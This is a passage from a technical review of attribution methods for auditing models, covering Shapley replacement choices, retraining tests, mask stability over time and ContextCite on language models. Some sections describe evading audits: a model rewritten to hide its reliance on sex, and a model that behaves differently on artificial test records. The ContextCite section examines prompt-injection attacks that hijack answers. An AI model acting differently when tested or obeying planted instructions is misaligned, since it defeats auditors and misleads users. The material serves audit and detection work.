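The choice of replacement also affects masks. In the preservation game with conditional replacement, keeping only B preserves the output, so the search may return a mask that keeps B, which the model does not use, and drops A, which it does. Removing one sensor at a time under the same replacement gives both sensors a score of zero, because each can be restored from the other. With interventional replacement, both procedures identify only A.

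### The case for intervention

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The true features may influence one another in complicated ways, but the entered numbers simply cause the output. To find the effect of one number, the analyst should change it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. This doesn't require knowing how the features are related in the world.

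Janzing and colleagues were responding to the popular SHAP software. Its theory required conditional replacement, but the software used interventional replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. They argue that the approximation was right and that attempts to bring it closer to conditional replacement were a mistake.

Their experiments use linear models, for which they take the correct attribution of feature j to be its weight times its difference from the average, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]). Interventional Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones, but that result was almost guaranteed because the formula is exactly the interventional Shapley value for a linear model.

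### The case for plausible replacements

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that intervention runs the model on inputs it was not trained on. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99 percent of them, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features are close to the opposite value from the other 15. An outlier detector classified every record correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five highest Shapley values.

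By this standard, interventional explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases when the features had little noise and in two thirds when they had more. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often. Interventional explanations do worse because they can combine two ordinary records into an outlier. If the analyst keeps ten features close to 1 and takes the rest from a random record, the rest will be close to 0 about half of the time, and the mixture will then look like an outlier.

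How Frye and colleagues made the data determines the correct answer in this test, just as the interventional formula determined it for the linear models. A detector that reacts to every such mixture does respond to all 20 features when someone changes them. Neither experiment can establish which question attributions should be used to answer.

In a second experiment, closer to an audit, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, while its conditional scores stayed similar to the original's.

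The altered network presumably relies on other features that indicate a person's sex. Frye and colleagues prove more generally that when other features determine sex exactly, a developer can rewrite any model so that it never reads the sex column and still makes the same predictions for all real people. The rewritten model would pass an interventional test, although any bias in its predictions would remain.

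Conditional replacement, by contrast, runs the model only on realistic records, so it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on those records. For example, it can't distinguish a model that uses the sex column from one that infers sex from a job title. In practice, it also needs a second model to supply the plausible values, and errors in that model become errors in the attribution.

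### Matching the replacement to the claim

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes interventional attributions as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data, and concludes that neither is the right choice in general.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under conditional replacement because it is correlated with the inputs the model uses. They think this could help detect bias, since a feature that a developer deliberately left out may still influence predictions through correlated inputs.

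Their example of being true to the model is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As with the linear models above, this result follows from the arithmetic. In this model, a feature's interventional score is the change in the log odds of default when that feature moves to its average. The applicant needs to know that change, so the example still supports their argument.

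Their example of being true to the data is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. A biologist wants to find those genes whether or not the model used them.

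*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which scores depend on how the features influence one another in the world. It shows that interventional scores contain only a feature's direct effect on the output. If a drug lowers blood pressure and the model's output depends only on blood pressure, the drug's interventional score is zero. A causal score can include this indirect effect, but the analyst has to know which feature influences which. For two sensors that respond to a common cause and don't affect each other, causal and interventional scores are the same.

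For an auditor of a hospital model, the choice between an intervention and a conditional score depends on the wording of the claim. To test the claim "The model read the ethnicity column for this patient", the auditor needs an intervention. If changing only that column changes the output, the claim is true, even if the altered record is unlikely. A high conditional score for ethnicity doesn't establish the claim, as the body mass index example shows.

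An auditor who reports that "the model did not use ethnicity" should say which of two claims they tested. The first is that the model never read the ethnicity column, which is supported if many interventions on that column leave the predictions unchanged. The second is that information about ethnicity did not influence the predictions. Testing this also requires conditional replacement, because the model may use a postcode or a language preference instead.

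The auditor should also consider whether the developer had a reason to hide something. A model could use ethnicity in realistic records but switch to a harmless rule whenever a record looks artificial. Tests with unrealistic records would then miss the use of ethnicity. It is safer to change ethnicity to a value found among other patients with similar records, because the changed record is still realistic. This isn't possible for two sensors that always agree, since changing only one makes the record unrealistic, and real data can't reveal which sensor the model uses.

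The names of the two approaches don't reliably show what someone computed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional approach, whereas Chen and colleagues list them under the conditional approach. So an auditor should ask how the software drew the replacement values.

### Removing inputs and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) trains a new network on the altered inputs so that they resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues replace the pixels that an attribution ranks highest with the average colour. A better attribution should lead to a larger drop in the new network's accuracy. They repeat this for several fractions of pixels removed, training five networks for each.

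Their strongest evidence for retraining comes from removing 90 percent of each image at random. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs was 76.68 percent accurate on intact images. On the altered images, its accuracy was 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.53 percent after retraining. The altered images therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it. Under ROAR, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

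Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless or other inputs may contain the same information.

In the two-sensor example, if ROAR removes sensor A and retrains, the new model uses sensor B and loses no accuracy. An attribution that correctly ranks A first would look worthless until ROAR had removed both sensors.

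The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR have a related problem. Each record has 16 features, and only the first four depend on the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features on top. When they removed those features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look correct. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that ROAR evaluates rankings correctly.

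But their formula also adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features, and the 12 uninformative features are useful for cancelling it. In a simpler version, feature 1 is the signal plus noise and feature 2 is the noise alone. The best model outputs feature 1 minus feature 2, so it relies on a feature that has no connection with the label. A model retrained without the 12 uninformative features can cancel the noise using just the other four. Working through the printed formula suggests that their original linear model uses the 12 to cancel noise. If it does, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relies on them, and ROAR correctly showed that the label can be predicted without them.

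Frye and colleagues found the same link between retraining and the data. They trained 1,024 models to predict drug use, one for every subset of ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single fixed model. Retraining tests are thus better suited to finding which inputs contain information than to finding which of several equivalent inputs a deployed model uses.

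*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR, so a method's score also depends partly on how smooth its attributions are.

### Training the model to tolerate masks

Hase and colleagues instead train the original model on masked inputs too. For every text in a training batch, they add a masked copy with the same label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing words.

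If a hospital deploys the mask-tolerant model, the auditor can test the deployed model itself, one patient at a time. This is an advantage over ROAR and EVAL-X, the separate network that judges selected inputs, because both use a model other than the one that makes the decisions.

Training with masks doesn't help an auditor who receives an ordinary model already in use. Retraining that model to tolerate masks would produce a different one, and may change more than its response to masks. In the two-sensor example, a model trained only on complete records can ignore sensor B. If training sometimes hides A, the model has a reason to learn to use B. The retrained model would then rely on both sensors, so an attribution that credits both would describe it correctly but not the original model. Hase and colleagues also don't claim to have entirely removed the influence of the random starting weights.

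### Sufficiency and necessity in TimePNS

More recent work on time series combines the preservation and deletion games. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that most existing masks are sufficient to preserve a prediction but may contain inputs that the prediction doesn't need. Their method, TimePNS, is based on the probability that a set of inputs M is both sufficient and necessary:

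PNS(M) = P(the class stays the same when only M is kept, and changes when M is replaced)

The randomness comes from the replacement values. In the earlier example, the series is 3, 8, 5, 8 and the model outputs the larger of the readings at steps 2 and 4. If the model predicts "high" when that output is above 5, and the replacement is always 0, then keeping only step 2 preserves the prediction. Replacing only step 2 also preserves it, so the PNS of step 2 is 0. Steps 2 and 4 together have a PNS of 1, so the definition handles duplicates well. The whole series also has a PNS of 1, so the method still needs a penalty on the size of the mask.

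PNS is less useful when the model makes the same prediction for a record made up entirely of replacements as for the original. If it predicts survival for such a record, replacing a survivor's readings is unlikely to change the prediction, so most masks will have a PNS close to 0.

TimePNS draws the replacement for each cell independently from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of that cell in the training data. Each value may be reasonable by itself, but the sequence is unrealistic. A patient's age, for example, would differ from hour to hour. Heart rates would also change too much. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute and a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next. Real readings then change by about 4 beats per minute each hour on average, while independent draws change by about 17. A model that treats an unstable heart rate as a danger sign may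 raise an alarm because of the replacement.

Ma and colleagues recognise that changing readings directly can break the links between readings at different times. To estimate necessity during training, they encode the series as a set of hidden factors, change one factor, calculate the effect on later factors, and decode the result into a new series for the model. The factor's necessity score is the drop in the model's confidence, and they use this score to refine the mask.

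This respects temporal dependence better but introduces two other problems. First, the printed score compares the model's output for the real series with its output for a decoded one, so decoding error can count as necessity even if the changed factor is irrelevant. Comparing two decoded series, one with the change and one without, would avoid this. Second, changing one factor also changes later ones, so a factor can receive credit for effects that reach the model through other readings, as sensor B did under conditional replacement.

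On three artificial datasets, TimePNS had the best AUPRC but never the best AUR.

| Dataset | AUPRC, TimePNS | AUPRC, best rival | AUR, TimePNS | AUR, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.746 | 0.688 | 0.316 | 0.429 |
| LowVar | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.803 | 0.900 |
| FreqShapes | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.640 | 0.643 |

Ma and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on the cells where two methods disagree. They took the top 25 percent of cells according to TimePNS and according to a rival, either TimeX or TimeX++, and set aside the cells that both had chosen, which left two sets of equal size. They then replaced each set in turn and measured the change in the model's output. On three real datasets, counting only the model's confident predictions, replacing the cells that only TimePNS had chosen changed the output more in five of six comparisons. However, the replacement was again independent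 random noise, so the test favours cells where noise is disruptive.

Ma and colleagues also describe one recording from an epilepsy dataset. Three methods each selected half of the recording, and keeping only that half preserved the prediction in every case. Removing the half chosen by TimeX lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. A mask can therefore be sufficient for a prediction while revealing very little about what the prediction needs, though one recording isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

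### TimeSliver's retrained evaluation

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining to compare attributions of time series. The paper's classifier, also called TimeSliver, has a built-in attribution. It combines segments of the series linearly before its final layer, so each time step's contribution can be calculated. The attribution explains only TimeSliver's own predictions, so a hospital would have to replace its existing model to use it.

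For the evaluation, Pandey and colleagues keep the top-ranked time steps of each series and set the rest to zero in both the training and test data. They retrain four kinds of network on the modified data, average their accuracy, and plot it against the percentage of steps kept. The area under the first fifth of this curve would be 20 if accuracy were always perfect.

| Attribution | Animal sounds | Sleep stages | Machine faults |
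|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.06 | 9.33 | 8.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.34 | 14.24 | 14.76 |
| TimeX++ | 11.20 | 11.84 | 13.83 |
| TimeSliver | 11.35 | 14.52 | 14.99 |

Dividing by 20 gives the average accuracy. For sleep stages, it was about 73 percent with the steps chosen by TimeSliver, 71 percent with those from integrated gradients, and 47 percent with random steps. The best attributions therefore find informative steps, but the differences between the best methods are small. On animal sounds, TimeSliver's lead over TimeX++ is no larger than the standard deviation. Integrated gradients came second on two datasets and did worse than chance on the third.

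These scores can't show which attribution is most faithful to a model. Most of the rival methods explained a convolutional network and TimeSliver explained itself, but the scores came from newly trained networks of four kinds. The evaluation measures how much class information the selected steps contain, which is a property of the data. Pandey and colleagues also note that retraining results are sensitive to whether zeros or other values replace the hidden steps.

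On the sleep data, the networks' accuracy fell sharply when they received all the time steps. Pandey and colleagues attribute this drop to segments that count against the correct class. Another possible cause is encoding, where the positions of the kept steps reveal which class the first model predicted. A weaker network could learn to use those positions, but could no longer do so once every step was visible.

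They test the steps that count against a prediction by setting the top 2 percent of them to zero and comparing the model's score for the predicted class before and after. They describe no retraining for this test, so the out-of-distribution problem returns. On the sleep data, the score rose by 0.26 for TimeSliver and 0.16 for integrated gradients, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.17. Zeroing random steps lowered it by 0.11, which gives some idea of the effect of the zeros themselves. An auditor could also check whether the altered series still look realistic. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) does this for counterfactuals with three standard anomaly detectors. A series that fails the check is a poor basis for a claim about real patients, and even one that passes may be unfamiliar to the model.

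## Do attributions stay comparable as data arrive and models are retrained?

Suppose a hospital retrains its mortality model, and an auditor reports that the new version relies more on laboratory values than last year's. The auditor is comparing two attributions made a year apart, and four things may have changed between them.

| What changed | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The random start of the mask search | Repeat the search with one model on one record |
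| The window of readings that the model receives | Follow each reading by clock time, not by its position in the window |
| The patients | Run one model on old and new records |
| The model | Run both models on the same records |

Only a difference between the two models on the same records supports the auditor's report. If the random initialization caused the difference, there is nothing to explain. If the patients changed, the old model would show the same shift, so reverting to it would not help.

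### Two versions, ten searches

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor takes one patient's record, runs the mask search on the old and new models, and calculates the percentage of the total mask value that falls on laboratory readings. The auditor repeats the search four times for each model, changing only the random start.

| Search | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 42 |
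| 2 | 42 | 33 |
| 3 | 35 | 45 |
| 4 | 44 | 31 |
| 5 | 34 | 39 |
| Average | 37 | 38 |

The old model's results range from 30 to 44 percent across random starts, so the random start alone can produce a difference as large as the 12-point rise an auditor would report after only the first search. The two models' averages differ by 1 point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −8 to +10.

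The five searches don't show that reliance stayed the same, either. With this much variation, the auditor would need about 22 searches per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true change of 5 points.

### How much do learned masks vary between searches?

The most direct evidence comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions from items and the links between them. GNNExplainer learns a mask over those links in a preservation game. In *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran it twice on a sentence the model had classified as positive. The sentence says that a film "isn't going to win any academy awards" but will "definitely win some hearts". One run selected "definitely win some hearts" and the other selected "win academy awards", which comes from the unfavourable half.

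A later version of this work, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), measured how much GNNExplainer's top six links varied over five runs per graph. The average distance between runs was 4.39. If this distance counts every link that only one of the two runs selected, about two of the six links changed from run to run.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to an objective that depends only on the prediction, which several different subgraphs can preserve. Two equal readings in a time series cause the same problem. Zhao and colleagues also require the model's internal representation of the masked graph to resemble that of the original. This made the masks more consistent, but an outside auditor may not have access to those representations.

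For time series, no published study appears to have measured how much individual cells of a Dynamask, ExtrMask or ContraLSP mask change between random starts. Researchers usually report the spread of an average score instead. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) ran each method five times on MIMIC-III. The standard error of ExtrMask's cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which adds up the changes in output as the top-ranked inputs are removed one by one, was less than 1 percent of its value. This doesn't show that the masks are stable, because different masks can get the same score. In the earlier series with two equal readings, a mask that keeps only the first reading and one that keeps only the second have identical sufficiency and comprehensiveness but no cell in common.

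A search with a fixed start can also look more reliable than it is. Dynamask starts with 0.5 in every cell, so repeated runs should give nearly the same mask, but a different start might produce a different one. *SSplain* (2025) compared two starts for a mask method applied to images of premature babies' retinas. Starting with a mask of all ones gave less sparse and less smooth attributions than starting from pixel brightness, even with 400 iterations instead of 50. *Start Smart* (2025) uses the model's gradients to choose the start. This mainly makes the search faster, but in some cases it also improves the final performance, so the start must affect the result in those cases. An auditor should therefore vary the start, even if the software fixes it by default.

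More computation helps some methods more than others. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) averages the effects of many random masks, and its results vary less between seeds as the number of masks grows. A longer search for a learned mask may only make it favor one of two duplicate readings more strongly. Averaging the masks from many searches is more useful, because two duplicates that each appear in half of the masks both average 0.5.

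*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) examines how many runs are needed to estimate the stability of LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method. Five runs gave nearly the same estimates as larger numbers of runs, with a mild deviation on one dataset. This may not hold for learned masks, and the invented example above shows how five runs can leave a wide margin of error.

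### When two methods disagree

Changing the attribution method between two dates also adds a difference unrelated to the model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, a sampled version of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods, but did not test learned masks.

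One of their models, a type of recurrent network called a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, sorted news sentences by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of these words had the same rank in both lists.

That figure may overstate the disagreement. If one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them E, A, B, C, they share three of their top four words, but no word has the same rank. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on about 2 percent of the top positions and share about 25 percent of their top 11 words. The proportion of shared words is therefore more informative, and it was 61 percent for one pair of gradient methods.

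The same measure can overstate agreement when a dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so the lowest possible agreement is 60 percent.

When practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or gave no way to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree, which lets the developer control the amount of disagreement. But if the developer has trained for agreement, an auditor can't count that agreement as independent evidence that the attributions are faithful.

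Methods can also give different attributions because they measure different things, as interventional and conditional replacement do. An auditor comparing attributions from two dates should keep the method, the replacement and the penalty weights the same, then repeat the comparison with a second method.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Retraining can change an attribution even when the training data and the accuracy stay almost the same. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 models on each of several tabular datasets, changing only the random seed in one experiment and only one training example in another. They compared 24 models at a time (276 pairs) and measured how many of the top five features each pair shared for the same record. As a baseline, they compared different records within a single model.

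| Dataset | Same record, different seeds | Same record, one training example changed | Different records, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizure | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult income | 83% | 89% | 46% |

The experiment that trained models with different seeds provides the baseline. On the seizure data, two models' attributions for the same record were slightly less alike than one model's attributions for two different records, even though the models were about 97.5 percent accurate. Attributions were much more consistent on the income data, so an auditor can't tell whether attributions are stable without testing them.

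These attributions are gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each input. Black and colleagues prove that for any two-class model, another model can agree with it on the class of every input and still have almost completely different gradients. Masks replace whole readings, so they could be either more stable or less stable than gradients. No published study appears to have compared learned masks across many equally accurate retrained models.

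Averaging the attributions of several models doubled agreement on the main measures, on average. This helps an auditor only if the hospital also makes its decisions with that group of models, because an average over 15 models doesn't explain a prediction made by one of them.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tries to separate the effect of retraining from the effect of changing the test data. It compares SHAP rankings from 50 models and counts the pairs of features whose order is unstable. The share of unstable pairs was 23 percent when the models shared training and test data and differed only in their seeds, and 37 percent when each model had its own split of the data. The paper attributes the increase to the test data, but the training data also changed with each split, so some of the increase may come from the models.

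When attributions differ between equally accurate models, they can reflect a real difference in how the models work. One training run may produce a model that uses sensor A, and the next a model that uses sensor B. If the sensors always give the same readings, both models make the same predictions, but they will behave differently when one sensor fails. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found something similar in trained controllers that behaved identically under normal conditions. Their gradient-based attributions differed, and so did their behaviour when conditions changed.

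An auditor can therefore report that two particular models differ if repeated searches support it. To claim that a new year of data caused the difference, the auditor would also need several models trained on each year's data, because changing only the random seed might have produced the same difference.

### New patients, same model

A fixed model's attributions can change when its data change, and analysts can use this as a warning sign. In an example from *Explanation Shift* (2023), a model outputs x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The attributions change, but the predictions are distributed exactly as before, between 1 and 3, so a monitor that tracks only predictions would miss the swap.

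For this model, a feature's Shapley value is its reading minus its average in a reference dataset. With the training data as the reference, the average Shapley value rises from 0 to 1 for x₁ and falls from 0 to −1 for x₂. If the analyst updates the reference to match the new patients, both averages return to 0, so comparisons over time need a fixed reference.

A preservation mask would also change, but the change would be easy to misread. Suppose the mask replaces dropped readings with zero, and the search minimizes the absolute change in the output plus a penalty of 1 for each reading kept. The mask then keeps every reading above 1. It keeps only x₂ in the old data and only x₁ in the new data, so the model seems to have switched features, even though it still adds x₁ and x₂.

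*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if a model's predictions for two records differ, their Shapley values must differ too, because the values add up to the prediction minus a fixed average. Masks, however, can be the same even when the predictions differ. For example, if a model outputs the larger of the readings at steps 2 and 4, the series 3, 8, 5, 2 and 3, 9, 5, 2 can both have the mask (0, 1, 0, 0), although the outputs are 8 and 9. An unchanged mask is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. No published study appears to have tested whether learned masks can detect changes in data.

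When the patients and the model have both changed, the auditor can compare all four combinations of old and new patients with the old and new models. Each number in this invented example is the average share of the mask that falls on laboratory values.

| | Last year's patients | This year's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 38% |
| New model | 31% | 40% |

The two routine reports would show a rise from 30 to 40 percent. The change in patients accounts for 8 or 9 of those 10 points, and the change in model accounts for the other 1 or 2. This breakdown is possible only if the hospital has kept the old model and the old records.

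Some tools update importance scores continuously, such as *iSAGE* (2023), which uses a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature matters to a model overall. If the model also learns from the incoming data, a rising score could reflect a change in either the data or the model. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds that existing approaches, most of which repeat a static method at different times, are still limited in explaining how and why behaviour changes.

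The cause of an odd explanation is even harder to identify when the model predicts poorly. *DynSurvX* (2026) explains models that predict survival times and updates its Shapley explanations as new readings arrive. These explanations stayed coherent over time when the models performed well. The paper warns that when a model performs poorly after the data have shifted, an odd explanation may come from the model, the explanation method or both.

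### A window that moves forward

A monitoring model often receives only a window of the most recent readings, such as those from the last 48 hours. Each hour, a new reading enters the window, the oldest one leaves, and the rest move one place back. Leung and colleagues point out that a feature's importance can vary over time. With a moving window, even a single reading can change in importance as it ages.

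Suppose the window holds three hourly readings, and the model multiplies the newest by 0.3 and each of the other two by 0.1. The readings at hours 1 to 4 are 2, 1, 1 and 0. With a baseline of zero, each reading's contribution is its value times its weight.

| Reading | Contribution at hour 3 | Contribution at hour 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0.2 | – | −0.2 |
| Hour 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
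| Hour 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Hour 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The risk falls by 40 percentage points, although the model and the values of the readings stay the same. Half of the fall comes from the reading that left the window and half from the reading at hour 3, which lost weight as it aged.

Kim and colleagues prove that a change in prediction splits into the effects of readings that entered, stayed in or left the input if the attribution method has two properties. Its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and a fixed baseline, and its scores for the difference between two functions must equal its scores for the first minus its scores for the second. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Learned masks have neither, so subtracting one mask from another doesn't explain why a prediction changed.

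To apply other methods, Kim and colleagues attribute a new function, the prediction for the later window minus the prediction for the earlier one. They tested this on an LSTM that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 24 hours. They removed the 50 highest-ranked cells, replacing each reading with an earlier one. The resulting CPD, in thousandths, was 0.14 when the ranking came from subtracting two Dynamask masks and 11.72 when Dynamask explained the difference directly.

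They compared 14 existing methods in this setting and added their own, SWING, a version of integrated gradients. The table gives the CPD after removing the top 50 cells and after removing the bottom 50, along with the correlation between the scores and the effects of removal.

| Method | Top 50 removed | Bottom 50 removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 |
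| ExtrMask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| ContraLSP | 12.88 | 41.62 | 0.03 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |

For all 14 existing methods, removing the lowest-ranked cells changed the output more than removing the highest-ranked ones. With a random ranking, the two changes should be about equal. One possible reason is that carrying an earlier reading forward changes nothing when a laboratory value already repeats, so ranking such a value highly doesn't help a method. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't conclude from these rankings that the model ignored the lowest-ranked cells.

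SWING's lead may be partly due to the test, which favours methods that compare readings with earlier ones. SWING compares each reading with a window from one hour earlier, and the scorer replaces readings with earlier ones. Kim and colleagues chose this replacement because it produced more realistic records than zeros or averages did.

The same idea could help an auditor compare model versions. The auditor could run both models on one record and explain the difference between their outputs, instead of subtracting one mask from the other. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) takes a related approach, using a decision tree to describe where two models' predictions differ. No published study appears to have used learned masks to explain the difference between two models' outputs.

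The choice between the preservation and deletion games would matter. Suppose the old model reads sensor A, the new one reads sensor B, and the sensors always agree. The difference between the models' outputs is zero on every real record and when the same value replaces both readings, so the preservation game can return an empty mask and miss the change. The deletion game can find it, because replacing sensor A alone affects only the old model.

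## Do the same methods work on language models?

A language model is also a sequence model. It reads a sequence of tokens, returns a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the sequence and runs again. As with heart rates, an analyst can hide some tokens and see how the probabilities change, but both steps are harder with text.

Fractional masks and local averages have no direct equivalent in text, because no token lies a quarter of the way from "Tennessee" to "Ohio". Some methods shrink the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the resulting vectors don't correspond to any word. Deleting a token removes the need for a replacement, but it moves every later token forward and can change what the remaining words mean. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New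 York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Replacing words avoids moving the later tokens, but the new words have to read as language, or the model may be reacting to garbled text.

The outputs also differ. A mortality model returns one probability, whereas a 200-token answer consists of 200 predictions, each dependent on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so if every token has a probability of 90 percent, the answer's probability is less than one in a billion. Removing part of the input can lower it much further, even if the model merely comes to prefer other words for the same content.

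### Removing passages and fitting a line

ContextCite traces an answer to the documents that a user or a search tool supplied along with the question. It splits this context into d parts, usually sentences, and removes each part with probability one half. The model doesn't write a new answer. ContextCite computes the probability f(v) that the model now gives to its original answer, where v has a 1 for every part kept and a 0 for every part removed. After repeating this with n random removals, it fits a linear formula to the log odds:

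log[f(v)/(1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d·v_d

The weights w are the attribution scores. The fitting method, LASSO, minimises

(1/2n)·Σ(error)² + λ·Σ|w|

and its second term sets small weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the context. In theory, the number of removals needed grows with k·log(d), where k is the number of parts that matter. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

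Suppose a user asks when a clinic opens on Sundays, and the model answers "at 10". The context has four passages. Passage A lists the opening hours, B confirms that the weekend hours still apply, C is about parking and D is about staff. Suppose also that C and D have no effect. Then the four cases in which A and B are each present or absent cover all 16 combinations of passages.

| Kept from A and B | Probability of the answer | Log odds |
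|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 3 |
| A only | 73% | 1 |
| B only | 27% | −1 |
| Neither | 5% | −3 |

An ordinary regression on all 16 combinations gives A a weight of 4, B a weight of 2, and C and D weights of 0. With λ = 0.01, the value Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, LASSO lowers the weights of A and B to 3.96 and 1.96.

Now suppose A and B both state the opening time and either one is enough, so the log odds are 3 unless both are missing. Removing one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. ContextCite gives each a weight of 2.96, which correctly marks both as important. But its fitted line predicts that removing A alone lowers the probability from 99 to 82 percent, when it actually stays at 95 percent.

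The problem gets worse with more copies. With five, a random removal takes out every copy only once in 32 tries on average, so there is a 36 percent chance that none of 32 removals does. The answer then never changes, and every copy gets a score of zero. With nine copies, even unlimited removals don't help, because each copy's weight would otherwise be 0.02 and LASSO sets any weight below 0.04 to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear formula may fail when many parts contain the same information. They suggest testing it on removals left out of the fit, but that test would usually miss the problem too, because most of those removals also leave at least one copy in place.

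### How ContextCite did on 2024 models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The main models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, both from 2024, so the results don't show how well the method works on current models. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

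One of the two measures was how far the answer's log-probability fell after the top-ranked sentences were deleted. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of further random deletions. Both measures use deletions, which gives ContextCite an advantage over attention and gradients because it learns from random deletions.

The ContextCite paper also tests whether the method ranks planted text first when instructions planted in the context have hijacked the model's answer. The main text reports that it does so more than 95 percent of the time, but the appendix supports this for only one of three sets of attacks.

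| Model and attack | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, found by optimisation | 22 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, found by optimisation | 91 | 99% |

At least one of the misses may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, because of the self-immolation. As with the artificial time series, the model had not used the planted answer.

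The earlier part of an answer can also obscure the source of a later statement, because ContextCite leaves that part in place when it attributes the statement. Suppose the model has written "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the analyst attributes only the second sentence, removing the passage with the birth year may change nothing, because the first sentence still gives the year. Attributing both sentences together avoids this problem but doesn't show which passage each claim came from.

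### Replacing tokens with another model's predictions

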